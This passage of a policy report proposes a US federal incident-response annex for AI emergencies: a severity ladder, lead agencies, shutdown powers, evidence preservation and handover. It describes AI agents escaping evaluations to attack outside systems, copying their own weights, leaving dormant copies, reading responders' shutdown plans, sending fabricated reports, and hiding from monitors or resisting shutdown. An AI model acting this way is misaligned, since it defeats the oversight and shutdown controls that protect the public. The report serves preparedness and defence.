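Under a narrower test, the annex would start only if ending the incident required someone to stop, examine or withdraw an AI system. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, NIST workshop slides, separates incidents in which AI is the target from those in which it deceives people or makes an attacker more capable. If a criminal uses AI to write a more convincing fraudulent email, the victim's security staff do much the same work as for any other fraudulent email, so the annex could exclude that case. It would cover an AI agent that is still attacking, including a hijacked one.

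Reasonable suspicion of an AI incident should be enough to start the annex. The FBI already treats a possible terrorist incident as terrorism until the Attorney General decides otherwise, and an AI annex could include a similar presumption. Agencies would sometimes respond to a suspected AI incident that turned out to be something else, but this would do little harm if they took only steps that were worth taking either way.

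### An illustrative ladder

The illustrative ladder below, made for this comparison, shows how such a trigger might work. No agency has proposed it. As on the cyber severity scale, higher levels are more severe, and the full response begins at level 3, the threshold for a significant cyber incident.

| Level | Observable threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Near miss | An agent tries to get past a limit and the controls stop it | The operator reports it later; no emergency call |
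| 1: Contained | An agent gets past a limit but reaches only the operator's own systems, and the operator confirms that every copy has stopped | The operator reports it within a day |
| 2: Outside effects | An agent enters or changes an outside system without permission, or an AI failure stops an essential service at one site | The operator or victim calls a federal watch centre within an hour; agencies warn others at risk |
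| 3: Uncontained | The operator can't confirm within an hour that every copy has stopped, copies are running on computers it doesn't control, or one AI failure stops essential services in several states | The annex applies in full and the lead agency coordinates the response |
| 4: Emergency | People are dying or in immediate danger, or 100,000 people have lost power, water or emergency care, and the AI system is still causing harm | FEMA coordinates help for the public; the president considers a disaster declaration |

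None of these thresholds requires anyone to know why the agent acted. An engineer can check whether every copy has stopped, and a state can count hospitals that have closed their emergency rooms. The victim can also start the process, which matters because Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

The numbers are arbitrary, and agencies would have to test them in exercises. An hour may be too long. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures could outpace human responders. Developers would need automatic controls to stop a fast-moving agent, and the ladder would mainly determine whom they told and who coordinated the response afterward.

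Developers may object that an hour is too short. At the NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warned against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Forum is an industry body whose members would benefit from longer deadlines, but early reports can contain serious mistakes. An annex could address this by asking for a phone call first and an analysis later, as reactor operators already provide. The Forum also cautioned that mandatory reporting is no substitute for the ability to respond, and a watch centre would be little help without responders to send.

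### Four ways to assign the lead

The existing plans assign the lead by place, by owner or licensor, by task or by cause. Each rule would work differently for AI.

The Coast Guard or the EPA leads the response to an oil spill, depending on where it happens. An AI incident may have no single location. The developer's office, the data centre running the agent and the computers it has damaged could be in three different countries, and the agent might move to another data centre during the response. Location could still determine the lead agency for a physical accident, such as one involving a delivery robot, or for an incident confined to a military network.

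The agency that owns or licenses the material usually leads the response to a radiation incident. Because no federal agency licenses AI developers, an AI annex would probably have to assign the lead based on who was using the system. HHS would lead for a hospital, the Department of Energy for a power company and the Treasury for a bank. These agencies know what happens when the service stops, though they may know little about the model. The annex would also need to name a fallback agency for AI agents with no obvious user.

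The cyber plan divides the lead by task. The FBI, CISA and ODNI could keep their present jobs in an AI incident, but the annex would have to add the job of finding, stopping and examining the AI system. Dividing the lead this way requires the fewest facts at the start, because the FBI can collect evidence and CISA can help victims before anyone knows what happened, but it leaves nobody in charge of the whole response.

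Assigning the lead by cause would match each incident to the agency with the most relevant skills. The FBI might lead when a person misuses AI, CISA when an agent acts without instructions, and the sector's regulator when a system malfunctions. But the lead could then change with each new finding about the cause. During the Hugging Face incident, the FBI might have led for the first week and handed over to CISA on 20 July, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. The transfer of the lead from HHS to FEMA during COVID-19 suggests that such a handover could go badly.

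The annex could combine these rules. Dividing the work by task makes the most sense in the first hours, provided one agency is also assigned to coordinate the others. If the incident turned out to be a malfunction affecting mainly one sector, that sector's agency could then take over.

### The candidates

Wasil and colleagues recommended defining each agency's duties more clearly and creating an AI emergency preparedness office, inspired by the White House's pandemic office. The AI office would write plans, forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's advisers. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to use existing institutions for incident response. The two ideas are compatible because a small planning office would still need other agencies' investigators and technicians in an emergency.

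Seven existing bodies have some claim to lead.

| Body | Legal authority | Technical skill | Round-the-clock operations | Access to developers | Power to convene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Can direct civilian federal agencies; advises companies | Cyber defence | Yes | Voluntary reports, with mandatory ones due from many infrastructure companies | Strong for cyber incidents |
| FBI | Criminal investigation, including warrants | Cyber investigation and forensics | Yes | Can compel evidence through the courts | Strong for investigations |
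| CAISSI | None over companies | Testing advanced AI models | None publicly known | Voluntary testing and incident reports | Technical groups only |
| Energy Department | Energy sector and its own nuclear facilities | National laboratories and supercomputers | Yes, for nuclear emergencies | Mainly through research | Strong for power failures |
| NSA | Foreign intelligence and national security systems | Cyber operations and AI security | Yes | Voluntary incident reports | Limited in civilian emergencies |
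| FEMA | Coordination and disaster money after a declaration | Little on AI | Yes | No special access | Strong across all agencies |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordination of intelligence agencies | Mostly through those agencies | Mostly through those agencies | Through the Super Intelligence Force | Strong for now, because of the Force |

CISA probably has the best claim to lead when an incident spreads through computer networks. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense as the lead for the AI sector's cybersecurity, citing its statutory mission, its work with eight other infrastructure sectors and its experience with problems that cross between them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also sees a role for CISA in sharing information about the risks of AI agents, according to *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing 'agentic' AI deployment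 risks*. Both arguments are about protecting systems in normal times, which is a different job from managing an emergency.

CISA may also be too weak to take on more work. Besides losing a third of its staff, it has lost nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The center adds that the White House's latest budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by another $700 million. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that a draft of the June executive order reduced CISA's role on software vulnerabilities from a central one to coordination only. It would be odd to make CISA responsible for AI emergencies while reducing its part in preventing them.

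The FBI would be a natural lead for an investigation because it can seek a warrant, so it could do more than CISA if a company refused to cooperate. But if an AI agent acted on its own, there might be no crime to investigate, which would make the FBI an awkward lead for a malfunction.

CAISI has the most relevant knowledge of how advanced models behave. But putting a testing centre in charge of emergencies could make it less useful. Companies probably share more with CAISI because it can't punish them, and they might share less if it could order a shutdown.

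The NSA has considerable cyber expertise, and its AI security centre is supposed to receive voluntary reports of control incidents. But many Americans would object to a military intelligence agency managing an emergency at a hospital or bank, and much of the NSA's work is too secret to share with local officials. The Brennan Center also warns that a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership could hamper the agency's work on the June order.

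The Energy Department could offer its laboratories, supercomputers and experience of sending scientists to emergencies. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST signed an agreement with the department's Office of Science in August 2026 to advance AI work, but it concerns research. Outside the energy sector and nuclear emergencies, the department has no obvious responsibility for an AI incident, so it would be more useful as a source of specialists than as the lead agency.

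If an AI system caused a blackout, FEMA would be the obvious agency to feed and shelter people, but it would have to rely on others to understand the AI system.

The Director of National Intelligence has a practical advantage, because Jay Clayton already leads the Super Intelligence Force. But his office doesn't manage domestic emergencies, and a permanent annex shouldn't depend on who holds a temporary job.

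No candidate agency combines knowledge of AI models, legal power over companies and experience of running emergencies. The smallest change to existing plans would be to make CISA the coordinator, with CAISI examining the AI system and the FBI investigating. That arrangement looks reasonable for incidents on computer networks, but less convincing when the main problem is a shortage of electricity or hospital beds.

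### Three incidents under the four rules

The table applies the four rules to three hypothetical incidents.

| Incident | By place | By owner or licensor | By task | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to outside servers | No clear lead | No licensor, so a fallback agency | FBI, CISA and ODNI, plus an agency to examine the agent | FBI if someone stole the model; CISA if the agent acted alone |
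| Attackers use AI against an electric utility | Federal regional offices near the utility | Energy Department | FBI, CISA and ODNI, with Energy helping to restore power | FBI |
| A faulty model update disables hospitals | Federal regional offices in the affected states | HHS | CISA helps the hospitals; little for the FBI or ODNI | HHS |

**An agent copies itself.** A developer's monitoring system detects the weights of an unreleased model leaving its data centre. Within hours, engineers find copies running on servers rented from two cloud companies, one of them abroad. A thief may have taken the model, or the model may have copied itself, and the first records could look much the same either way.

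This is level 3 on the ladder because the copies are outside the developer's control. If the lead depended on the cause, the FBI and CISA might spend the morning discussing which was in charge. With the work divided by task, the FBI could ask the cloud companies to preserve evidence while CISA warned other companies and CAISI helped engineers recognise further copies.

They would still disagree about some things. The FBI might want to keep a copy running to see whom it contacts, while the developer might want to shut them all down. Somebody has to decide quickly, so a coordinator needs the power to make that decision as well as to call a meeting. Shutting down one server may not be enough, since participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that an agent can have access to many connected services. Responders would also have to cancel its passwords and permissions. Gruetzemacher warns that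 an adversarial system could leave dormant copies on other devices, so responders should keep their controls in place until they have removed the threat. Any US lead agency would need a foreign government's help with the copy abroad.

**Attackers use AI against a utility.** A criminal group uses AI-written programs to attack an electric company's industrial controllers, and 200,000 homes lose power. This scenario is realistic, because in August 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were probing a widely used series of Siemens controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools.

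People instructed the AI system, so this isn't a control incident. The existing cyber and power outage plans also work fairly well here, and agencies would follow them in much the same way if the attackers had written the programs themselves.

An AI annex would add one useful step, contacting the model's developer. If the attackers were using a commercial model, the developer might be able to close their accounts and provide records of their prompts, so the FBI would need a contact there who could be reached at night. If they were running a model on their own computers, the developer could probably do very little. In either case, a short addition to the cyber plan would be better than a second plan with a different lead agency.

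**A faulty update disrupts hospitals.** A software company updates an AI model that several hundred hospitals use to check prescriptions and schedule operations. The new version rejects correct prescriptions and approves dangerous ones. The hospitals turn it off, but many no longer have enough staff who can do the work by hand, so they postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere.

The October definition probably excludes this incident, which could be the deadliest of the three, because nobody attacked anything and the model may never have breached a control. A trigger based on harm would include it at level 3 or 4, depending on how many patients were in danger.

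HHS is the best lead here because the urgent decisions are medical: which patients to move, which operations can wait and which hospitals most need extra staff. CISA could pass on instructions for restoring the old version, and CAISI could help the company find out what went wrong. The cyber plan alone would have the same weakness it had in the CrowdStrike failure, because none of its three leads decides who gets scarce help first.

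HHS would also have to tell hospitals which AI systems they could keep using. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend far more than necessary when they can't see why an AI system made a decision. A hospital that doesn't know what went wrong with its prescription checker might also turn off the system that reads its scans, even though that one still works.

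## Powers, money, technical teams and handover in an AI annex

Even if the agencies agreed that CISA should coordinate the response to an AI incident, with CAISI examining the system and the FBI investigating, they would still have to settle who calls CISA, who can make a developer act, who pays, and when CISA hands over to someone else. The government already has the authority or resources for some of these jobs, but many of the others depend on the developer's consent.

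### Notification

A developer that follows federal guidance notifies several parties after an incident. According to the National Law Review, the ten practices of October 2026 advise it to meet any legal duty to report to CISA and law enforcement, then to share AI-specific details with CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre. It should also tell the organisations whose systems the agent compromised, including those the agent only passed through. California may also require a report, and New York will require one from January 2027. The Super Intelligence Force is planning its own warning system.

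One phone number could replace most of the calls to federal agencies. CISA already has a round-the-clock operations centre, and the agencies could agree that it will take the first report and pass it on, as the National Response Center does for oil spills. CISA would alert the FBI, CAISI, the NSA and the agency responsible for the affected sector. Each would need someone on duty at all hours, and CAISI has no publicly known night shift.

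Victims need the same number. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that developers set up a channel for reports from outsiders, but victims can use that channel only if they know whose agent is attacking them. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had attacked it, so it probably had no developer to call.

The first report should be short enough to give over the phone:

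- who is calling, and a number that someone will answer all night
- which AI system is involved, if the caller knows, and whose computers it is using
- what it has done
- whether it is still running, and whether anyone has confirmed that every copy has stopped
- which accounts and tools it can use
- which other organisations it may have reached
- whether the caller has saved the logs

The October practices also recommend explaining the agent's behaviour, but that can wait. The agencies list a severity score for control incidents as future work, so the caller should describe the facts rather than assign a score.

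A binding reporting deadline is harder, because agencies can't impose one on companies by agreeing among themselves. CISA's unfinished rule would require reports within 72 hours, but it puts that duty on the victim. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours. That would cover some developers, but three days is far too long if an agent is still running. The one-hour deadline in the illustrative ladder would need legislation.

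Without a deadline, companies can be slow to confirm incidents. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May 2026, according to TechRadar.

### Stopping a system

For the government's own civilian networks, CISA could already issue an emergency directive about a dangerous AI system, as it did about SolarWinds.

Federal officials mostly have to ask a private company to stop an AI agent rather than order it to. Most developers would probably agree if the agent were attacking a hospital, and the October practices advise them to shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Officials still need to reach the right person. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry template, makes a company's incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while its engineers do the work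 and its lawyers advise. An annex could list that person's name and night-time phone number for each large developer and cloud provider.

If the company refused, the FBI could ask a court for a warrant. The 2021 Exchange warrant is a precedent for changing what is on private computers. But a search warrant requires probable cause linked to a crime. In the first hours, an intrusion by an AI agent will look much like any other intrusion, so a judge may well approve the warrant. The legal case could weaken as investigators learn that nobody told the agent to break in.

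The president has a broader but much older power under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets him close wire communication facilities after he proclaims a war or the threat of one, and radio stations in a wider range of emergencies. Congress wrote the section for telephones and radio, and it is unclear whether it would cover a data centre. That question should be settled before an emergency.

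A dependable power to order a shutdown would therefore need legislation. Congress would have to decide who can give the order, whether it binds cloud providers as well as developers, and how quickly a court must review it.

Shutting down the wrong system could also do a lot of harm. Saul (2026) heads the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, his slides for NIST's May workshop, he reports from that experience that customers often improvise, and that their fixes sometimes cause more damage than the attacker. They shut down an agent and corrupt the work of other systems that depend on it, or return to an older model and break the services built on the new one.

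Saul recommends deciding beforehand how to contain each part of an AI system, how each option would harm the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm. Nobody clearly has that authority in a federal response. A CISA official can't accept the risk to patients when a shutdown leaves a hospital without its prescription checker. An annex could require the coordinator to consult HHS before asking for such a shutdown, unless waiting would be more dangerous.

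### Logs, weights and access for federal experts

Responders may destroy evidence by shutting an agent down or rebuilding the computers it used. The October practices therefore advise developers to keep the model's weights, saved copies from earlier in training, network logs and records of actions that controls blocked.

Under the Stored Communications Act, federal investigators can already require a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request for another 90 days. The Act probably covers the records a cloud company holds for its customers. It may not cover a developer running its own model on its own computers, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as "records". Where the Act does not apply, the FBI would need a warrant, a subpoena or the developer's agreement.

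An order to preserve logs is useless if the company has already deleted them. TechRadar reports that companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach after 84 days, which would have left less than a week to save the oldest logs. The companies that Gemini breached may no longer have their logs.

Keeping everything has its own risks. Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that prompts and outputs can contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk. A hospital's logs could contain patients' medical details. An annex should specify who can read such records and when agencies must delete them. Saved weights also need protection because they could be a working copy of the system responders have just stopped.

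No general federal law gives CAISSI's staff the right to enter a developer's offices or log into its systems. FBI agents with a warrant can go in and bring specialists with them. Otherwise, access depends on consent, and a developer in trouble may want its lawyers to negotiate the terms first. CAISSI could avoid much of that delay by signing access agreements with developers in advance. The agreements would name the people allowed in and protect trade secrets.

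The government also has some leverage as a customer. Workshop participants wanted contracts with audit rights, incident notification clauses and commitments to keep evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. Federal agencies could put these terms in their own contracts and also require vendors to stop a system on request. The terms might apply only to systems the government buys, but agencies could add them without waiting for Congress.

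### Who pays

Agencies would pay for most of the first week from their regular budgets. Having 200 federal specialists work for seven days at $2,000 a day each would cost $2.8 million, which several large agencies could cover together. Moving patients out of several hundred hospitals would cost far more.

CISA's response fund could help after a cyber declaration, but it may not cover an incident in which an authorised AI system only gives dangerous answers. Disaster money is much more likely to be available after a blackout than after data theft.

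The developer has no general duty to repay the government. Courts have often refused to let governments recover the cost of emergency services unless a statute provides for it. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court rejected an attempt by Flagstaff, Arizona, to make a railway pay for an evacuation after tank cars of liquefied gas derailed. A court could order restitution after a criminal conviction, but that would take years and might never happen if the agent acted alone.

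Congress could make developers liable for response costs, as it did for oil spillers. It would then have to decide whether to cap the amount and whether a company should pay if its model was stolen. Liability alone wouldn't provide cash in the first week, so a standing fund would be useful too. Congress could also draw on the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor owners carry insurance and share the cost of compensating the public after a large accident at any of their plants.

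In the meantime, large developers could promise to reimburse agencies for incidents their systems cause. This would help, but a small company with no assets could make the same promise and be unable to keep it.

### Who can analyse a model within hours

On the first day, responders need to know whether an AI system is still running, where it is running, and what it can reach, but they don't need a full explanation of its behaviour. NIST's workshop, which had more than 400 participants, suggests that even these basic facts will be difficult to establish (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

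**Missing logs.** James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, called AI infrastructure "ephemeral" and "often unlogged" in a talk abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Amazon's customers often lack records of prompts and answers, the model's version history and the agent's decisions. As Saul puts it, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." A federal team can't recover these missing records after it arrives, so the annex would depend heavily on what companies had chosen to record.

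**Incidents that are hard to reproduce.** Engineers can often find an ordinary software fault by reproducing it, but this may not work with an AI system. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, argued at the workshop that an investigation will fail unless the operator has recorded in advance what is needed to reproduce the incident. That would presumably include the model version, its settings, the data it received and the state of its tools. Even then, investigators might have to run the system hundreds of times and report how often the behaviour returned, so officials should expect a probability instead of a definite cause.

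An AI agent may work through accounts and digital keys at several companies, so Lambros wants responders to contain it based on what it is authorised to do rather than where it is on a network. Saul warns that these accounts and keys are often missing from the inventories responders use, which makes it hard to tell what the agent could reach or what will fail when it loses access.

A developer can't cancel all of that access itself. Under the October practices, it should revoke credentials "under the organization's control", as TechRadar points out, so each victim has to cancel the ones it issued. The evidence is also scattered. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other suppliers may each control technical records or the means to fix the problem, so a response team would need a contact at all of them.

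The amount of evidence could also overwhelm the team. One analyst spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would need about 194 hours. Investigators would have to use AI to sort them. The October practices advise cross-checking the results with models from outside the family that caused the incident and having people verify the important facts. If CISA used only OpenAI's models, it could not do this cross-check when OpenAI's agents were suspected of causing the incident.

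The government has many of the necessary skills, but they are spread across CAISI, the FBI, CISA and the Energy Department. No publicly known team combines them and can deploy within hours, as Energy's nuclear teams can.

Workshop speakers disagreed somewhat about how new the work is. Saul thinks AI incidents need the same planning cycle as other computer incidents, applied to new equipment and new ways of failing. Lambros thinks existing plans still work in outline but have a specific weakness in each phase. Neither wants to start over, so a sensible team would be mostly experienced cyber responders, with a smaller group of model specialists.

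The "fly-away kits" in the AI Action Plan could supply some of the equipment, such as storage drives, analysis software and clean laptops, but not enough computing power to run the largest models. The agencies would need to reserve an isolated facility for that, perhaps at a national laboratory. The agencies could reserve one by agreement, but a permanent team would need money from Congress every year.

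Better guidance may also take a while. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

### If responders can't trust their networks

An AI agent with access to a company's email or chat could read the plan for shutting it down, much as the SolarWinds hackers might have read the responders' email. It might also send false instructions or flood CISA's operations centre with invented reports. This is plausible, since an Anthropic model has sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

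CISA already offers emergency officials priority on ordinary phone networks during congestion, and it has long run a shortwave radio programme for use when those networks fail. These services do less to verify who is speaking, which matters when software can imitate a colleague's voice.

The remedies are inexpensive and mostly old-fashioned. Responders should have a printed contact list, call people back on the numbers in it, and agree on code words before an emergency. They should move their discussions off any system the agent may have entered. Each agency should also be able to work for several days without the affected developer's AI tools, and should practise doing so, because staff who rely on a tool every day may have forgotten how to work without it.

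### Handover

The annex should require every change of lead agency to be in writing. A one-page order from the Secretary of Homeland Security could name the new lead, state when the change takes effect and list who reports to whom. If the agencies disagreed, the White House would decide. These rules would help avoid the confusion that followed the change of lead in March 2020.

**When an accident proves to be an attack.** The FBI should take over the investigation once there is reasonable evidence that someone directed or hijacked the AI system. The Attorney General already leads on suspected terrorism, but other attacks would need an agreement. CISA should keep coordinating until every copy of the system has stopped, because responders still have to contain it whether or not someone is directing it. The annex should also cover apparent attacks that turn out to be accidents, as in the Hugging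 Face case. The FBI would then keep the evidence, but the developer and CAISI would become more important.

**When physical harm calls for FEMA.** After a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA leads the overall federal response. Officials may wait too long for a declaration, so the annex could bring in FEMA as soon as an incident reached level 4 of the ladder. CISA and CAISI would continue to work on the AI system, and one of their officials would join the Unified Coordination Group.

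**When recovery begins.** CISA could stop leading the emergency response once responders had isolated or stopped every known copy of the AI, the developer and victims had cancelled its access, and essential services were working again, even if only by hand. An agency for the affected sector, such as HHS, would then lead the longer recovery. Because dormant copies could remain, the annex should let CISA take the lead back without starting over.

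Restarting the AI system is a separate decision. The October practices advise the developer to rebuild from versions it has verified, test its monitors and shutdown controls, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident. One way to check the new controls is to replay the agent's recorded actions, which requires good logs but doesn't require the agent to misbehave again. If the incident happened during training, the developer should also avoid a repair that teaches the model to hide the same behaviour.

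Under the practices, the developer's senior leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CAISI could offer a second opinion by agreement, but the federal government would need legislation to veto a private company's restart.

Somebody also has to investigate what caused an incident. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, according to ExecutiveGov. The board, which would have no regulatory role, could do some of the work of the old Cyber Safety Review Board.

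### Telling other countries

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day, using "AI" instead of "SI", as ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

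It is unclear whether the channel works yet. Before his trip to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed setting up a direct channel as an aim of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the summit, he said Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

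Governments have written much more detailed rules for nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union didn't announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China are both parties.

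| | Nuclear convention | US–China AI channel, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely radioactive release that could cross a border and threaten another country's safety | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no definition |
| Timing | "Forthwith" | No deadline |
| Recipients | Countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The other government |
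| Contents | Time, place and nature of the accident, followed by its cause, likely development and protective measures | Not specified |
| Contact points | One in each country, available at all times | Not specified |
| Legal force | Treaty | Political agreement |

The convention would be a good model for the contents of a message, but it has no real means of punishing a country that stays silent. It also works partly because other countries can measure radiation for themselves. China couldn't easily verify an American claim that an AI agent in its power grid had escaped by accident, and might suspect a deliberate attack. The annex should therefore let officials share technical evidence quickly, such as the addresses the agent was using and signs that would help China find other copies.

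The coordinator should be responsible for warning any affected government, with the State Department's help. A channel to Beijing, for example, wouldn't have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. The president can assign this duty without a new law, but developers should agree in advance to let agencies share basic facts from their reports. The US government still can't warn anyone about an incident that the developer hasn't reported to it.

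### A skeleton annex

The table uses the illustrative ladder from the previous section and assumes that CISA coordinates. "Agreement" means that agencies or companies could arrange the item without a new law, although companies could refuse.

| Item | What the annex would specify | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Incidents that end only when someone stops, examines or withdraws an AI system | Agreement |
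| Trigger | Reasonable suspicion of such an incident, with a full response at level 3 | Agreement |
| Roles | CISA coordinates, the FBI investigates and CAISSI examines the system | Agreement |
| Contact point | CISA's operations centre takes the call and alerts the other agencies | Agreement |
| First report | Seven facts, given by phone | Agreement |
| Reporting deadline | One hour for incidents with outside effects, binding on developers and operators | Needs legislation |
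| Shutdown on civilian federal networks | CISA issues an emergency directive | Existing authority |
| Voluntary shutdown by a company | Named contacts at developers and cloud providers | Agreement |
| Compulsory shutdown by a company | A federal order with prompt court review | Needs legislation |
| Cloud customers' records | Investigators require the provider to preserve them for 90 days, renewable once | Existing authority |
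| A developer's own logs and weights | The developer preserves them; the FBI seeks a warrant if it refuses and a crime is likely | Agreement |
| Access for federal experts | Terms signed before an incident | Agreement |
| First-week costs | Agency budgets, then CISA's fund if the Secretary makes a declaration | Existing authority |
| Repayment | The developer's liability for federal response costs | Needs legislation |
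| Technical team | Named specialists from CISA, the FBI, CAISSI, the NSA and Energy, on call | Agreement |
| Isolated computing | A reserved facility for running suspect models | Agreement |
| Communications | Priority calls, radio, printed contacts and code words | Existing authority |
| Handover after an attack | The FBI leads the investigation; CISA coordinates until every copy stops | Agreement |
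| Handover to FEMA | FEMA leads the overall response after a Stafford Act declaration | Existing authority |
| Start of recovery | A written order transfers the lead to the affected sector's agency | Agreement |
| Restart of the AI system | Federal approval before the developer resumes | Needs legislation |
| Foreign notification | The coordinator and the State Department warn affected governments | Existing authority |

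## Annex, revised cyber plan, presidential directive or statute

The president could name a lead agency for AI incidents within days, but only an act of Congress could give that agency dependable power to make a company shut down its system. FEMA could write an annex, or CISA could add a chapter on AI to its unfinished cyber plan. Neither would create new powers, but both could include practical details that directives and laws usually omit.

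| Instrument | Who adopts it | Likely speed | Power it adds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident annex | FEMA, with the other agencies | A year or more; the next review of the operational plan is due in 2027 | None | The agencies withdraw or replace it |
| AI chapter in the cyber plan | CISA, with the other agencies | Months in principle, but the draft is already two years old | None | CISA revises the plan |
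| Presidential directive | The president | Days or weeks | Names a lead and gives orders to agencies, within existing law | Any president revokes or ignores it |
| Act of Congress | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Usually a year or more | Powers over companies, money and liability | Congress repeals it, or it expires |

### A plan without a new law

No member of Congress or think tank appears to have published a proposal for an AI incident annex. The closest thing the law requires is the catastrophic annex that Congress ordered in 2022. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and DHS must report to Congress within a year of the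 exercise. But the law sets no deadline for the annex itself, so DHS can delay both the exercise and the report by not writing it.

An AI chapter in the cyber plan would be easier, because CISA already has a draft open. The chapter could be short, and might keep the three existing leads and add the job of examining and stopping the AI system, assigned to CAISSI. Senator Chuck Schumer made a related request in a letter to DHS about hospitals, power grids and other services that attackers might target with AI. According to CyberScoop, he wanted a plan by 1 July 2026 for working with state and local governments. It is unclear whether he got one.

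But the chapter would have the same limits as the cyber plan and would be little help to hospitals after a faulty model update. Adding a contentious new subject could also delay a revision that CISA had meant to finish in 2024.

### What a president can do alone

A directive could settle who leads. President Obama's Directive 41 did this for cyber incidents in 2016, and it has survived three changes of party in the White House. Other directives have been less durable. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Almost a year later, Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, still described the fate of Biden's guidance on AI for national security agencies as uncertain. Such uncertainty would be dangerous in an emergency plan because officials might disagree about whether it still applied. Presidents can also classify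 directives, so one on AI incidents could already exist.

A directive can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted, but it can tell agencies to use their existing powers in new ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This suggests that the government has more leverage over AI companies than its emergency plans mention. Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, though, so they probably wouldn't stop an agent already running on its developer's computers in Virginia.

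A directive would most likely come from the Super Intelligence Force, whose report is due in February 2027. Naming a lead agency would fit its assignment to improve the government's response under existing law.

### The bill that comes closest

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let DHS order a shutdown. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which CISA would then check. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Violating the order could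 cost up to $20 million a day.

DHS could give such an order after a "covered incident", which includes an AI system that:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

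The last item is very broad, so DHS could often act before anyone was hurt. But the definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's text is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't cover the attack because it began during an evaluation. DHS could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. The sponsors should clarify the exclusion, since whether the bill covers the best-known incident of the year shouldn't depend on how a court reads it.

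The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It wouldn't cover a thief running a stolen copy of a model. The bill specifies who can order a shutdown but doesn't put anyone in charge of the wider response. If CISA held the shutdown power, it would have a strong claim to lead that response, much as the Coast Guard's authority over spills makes it the obvious lead at sea.

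### Other bills, and where their reports would go

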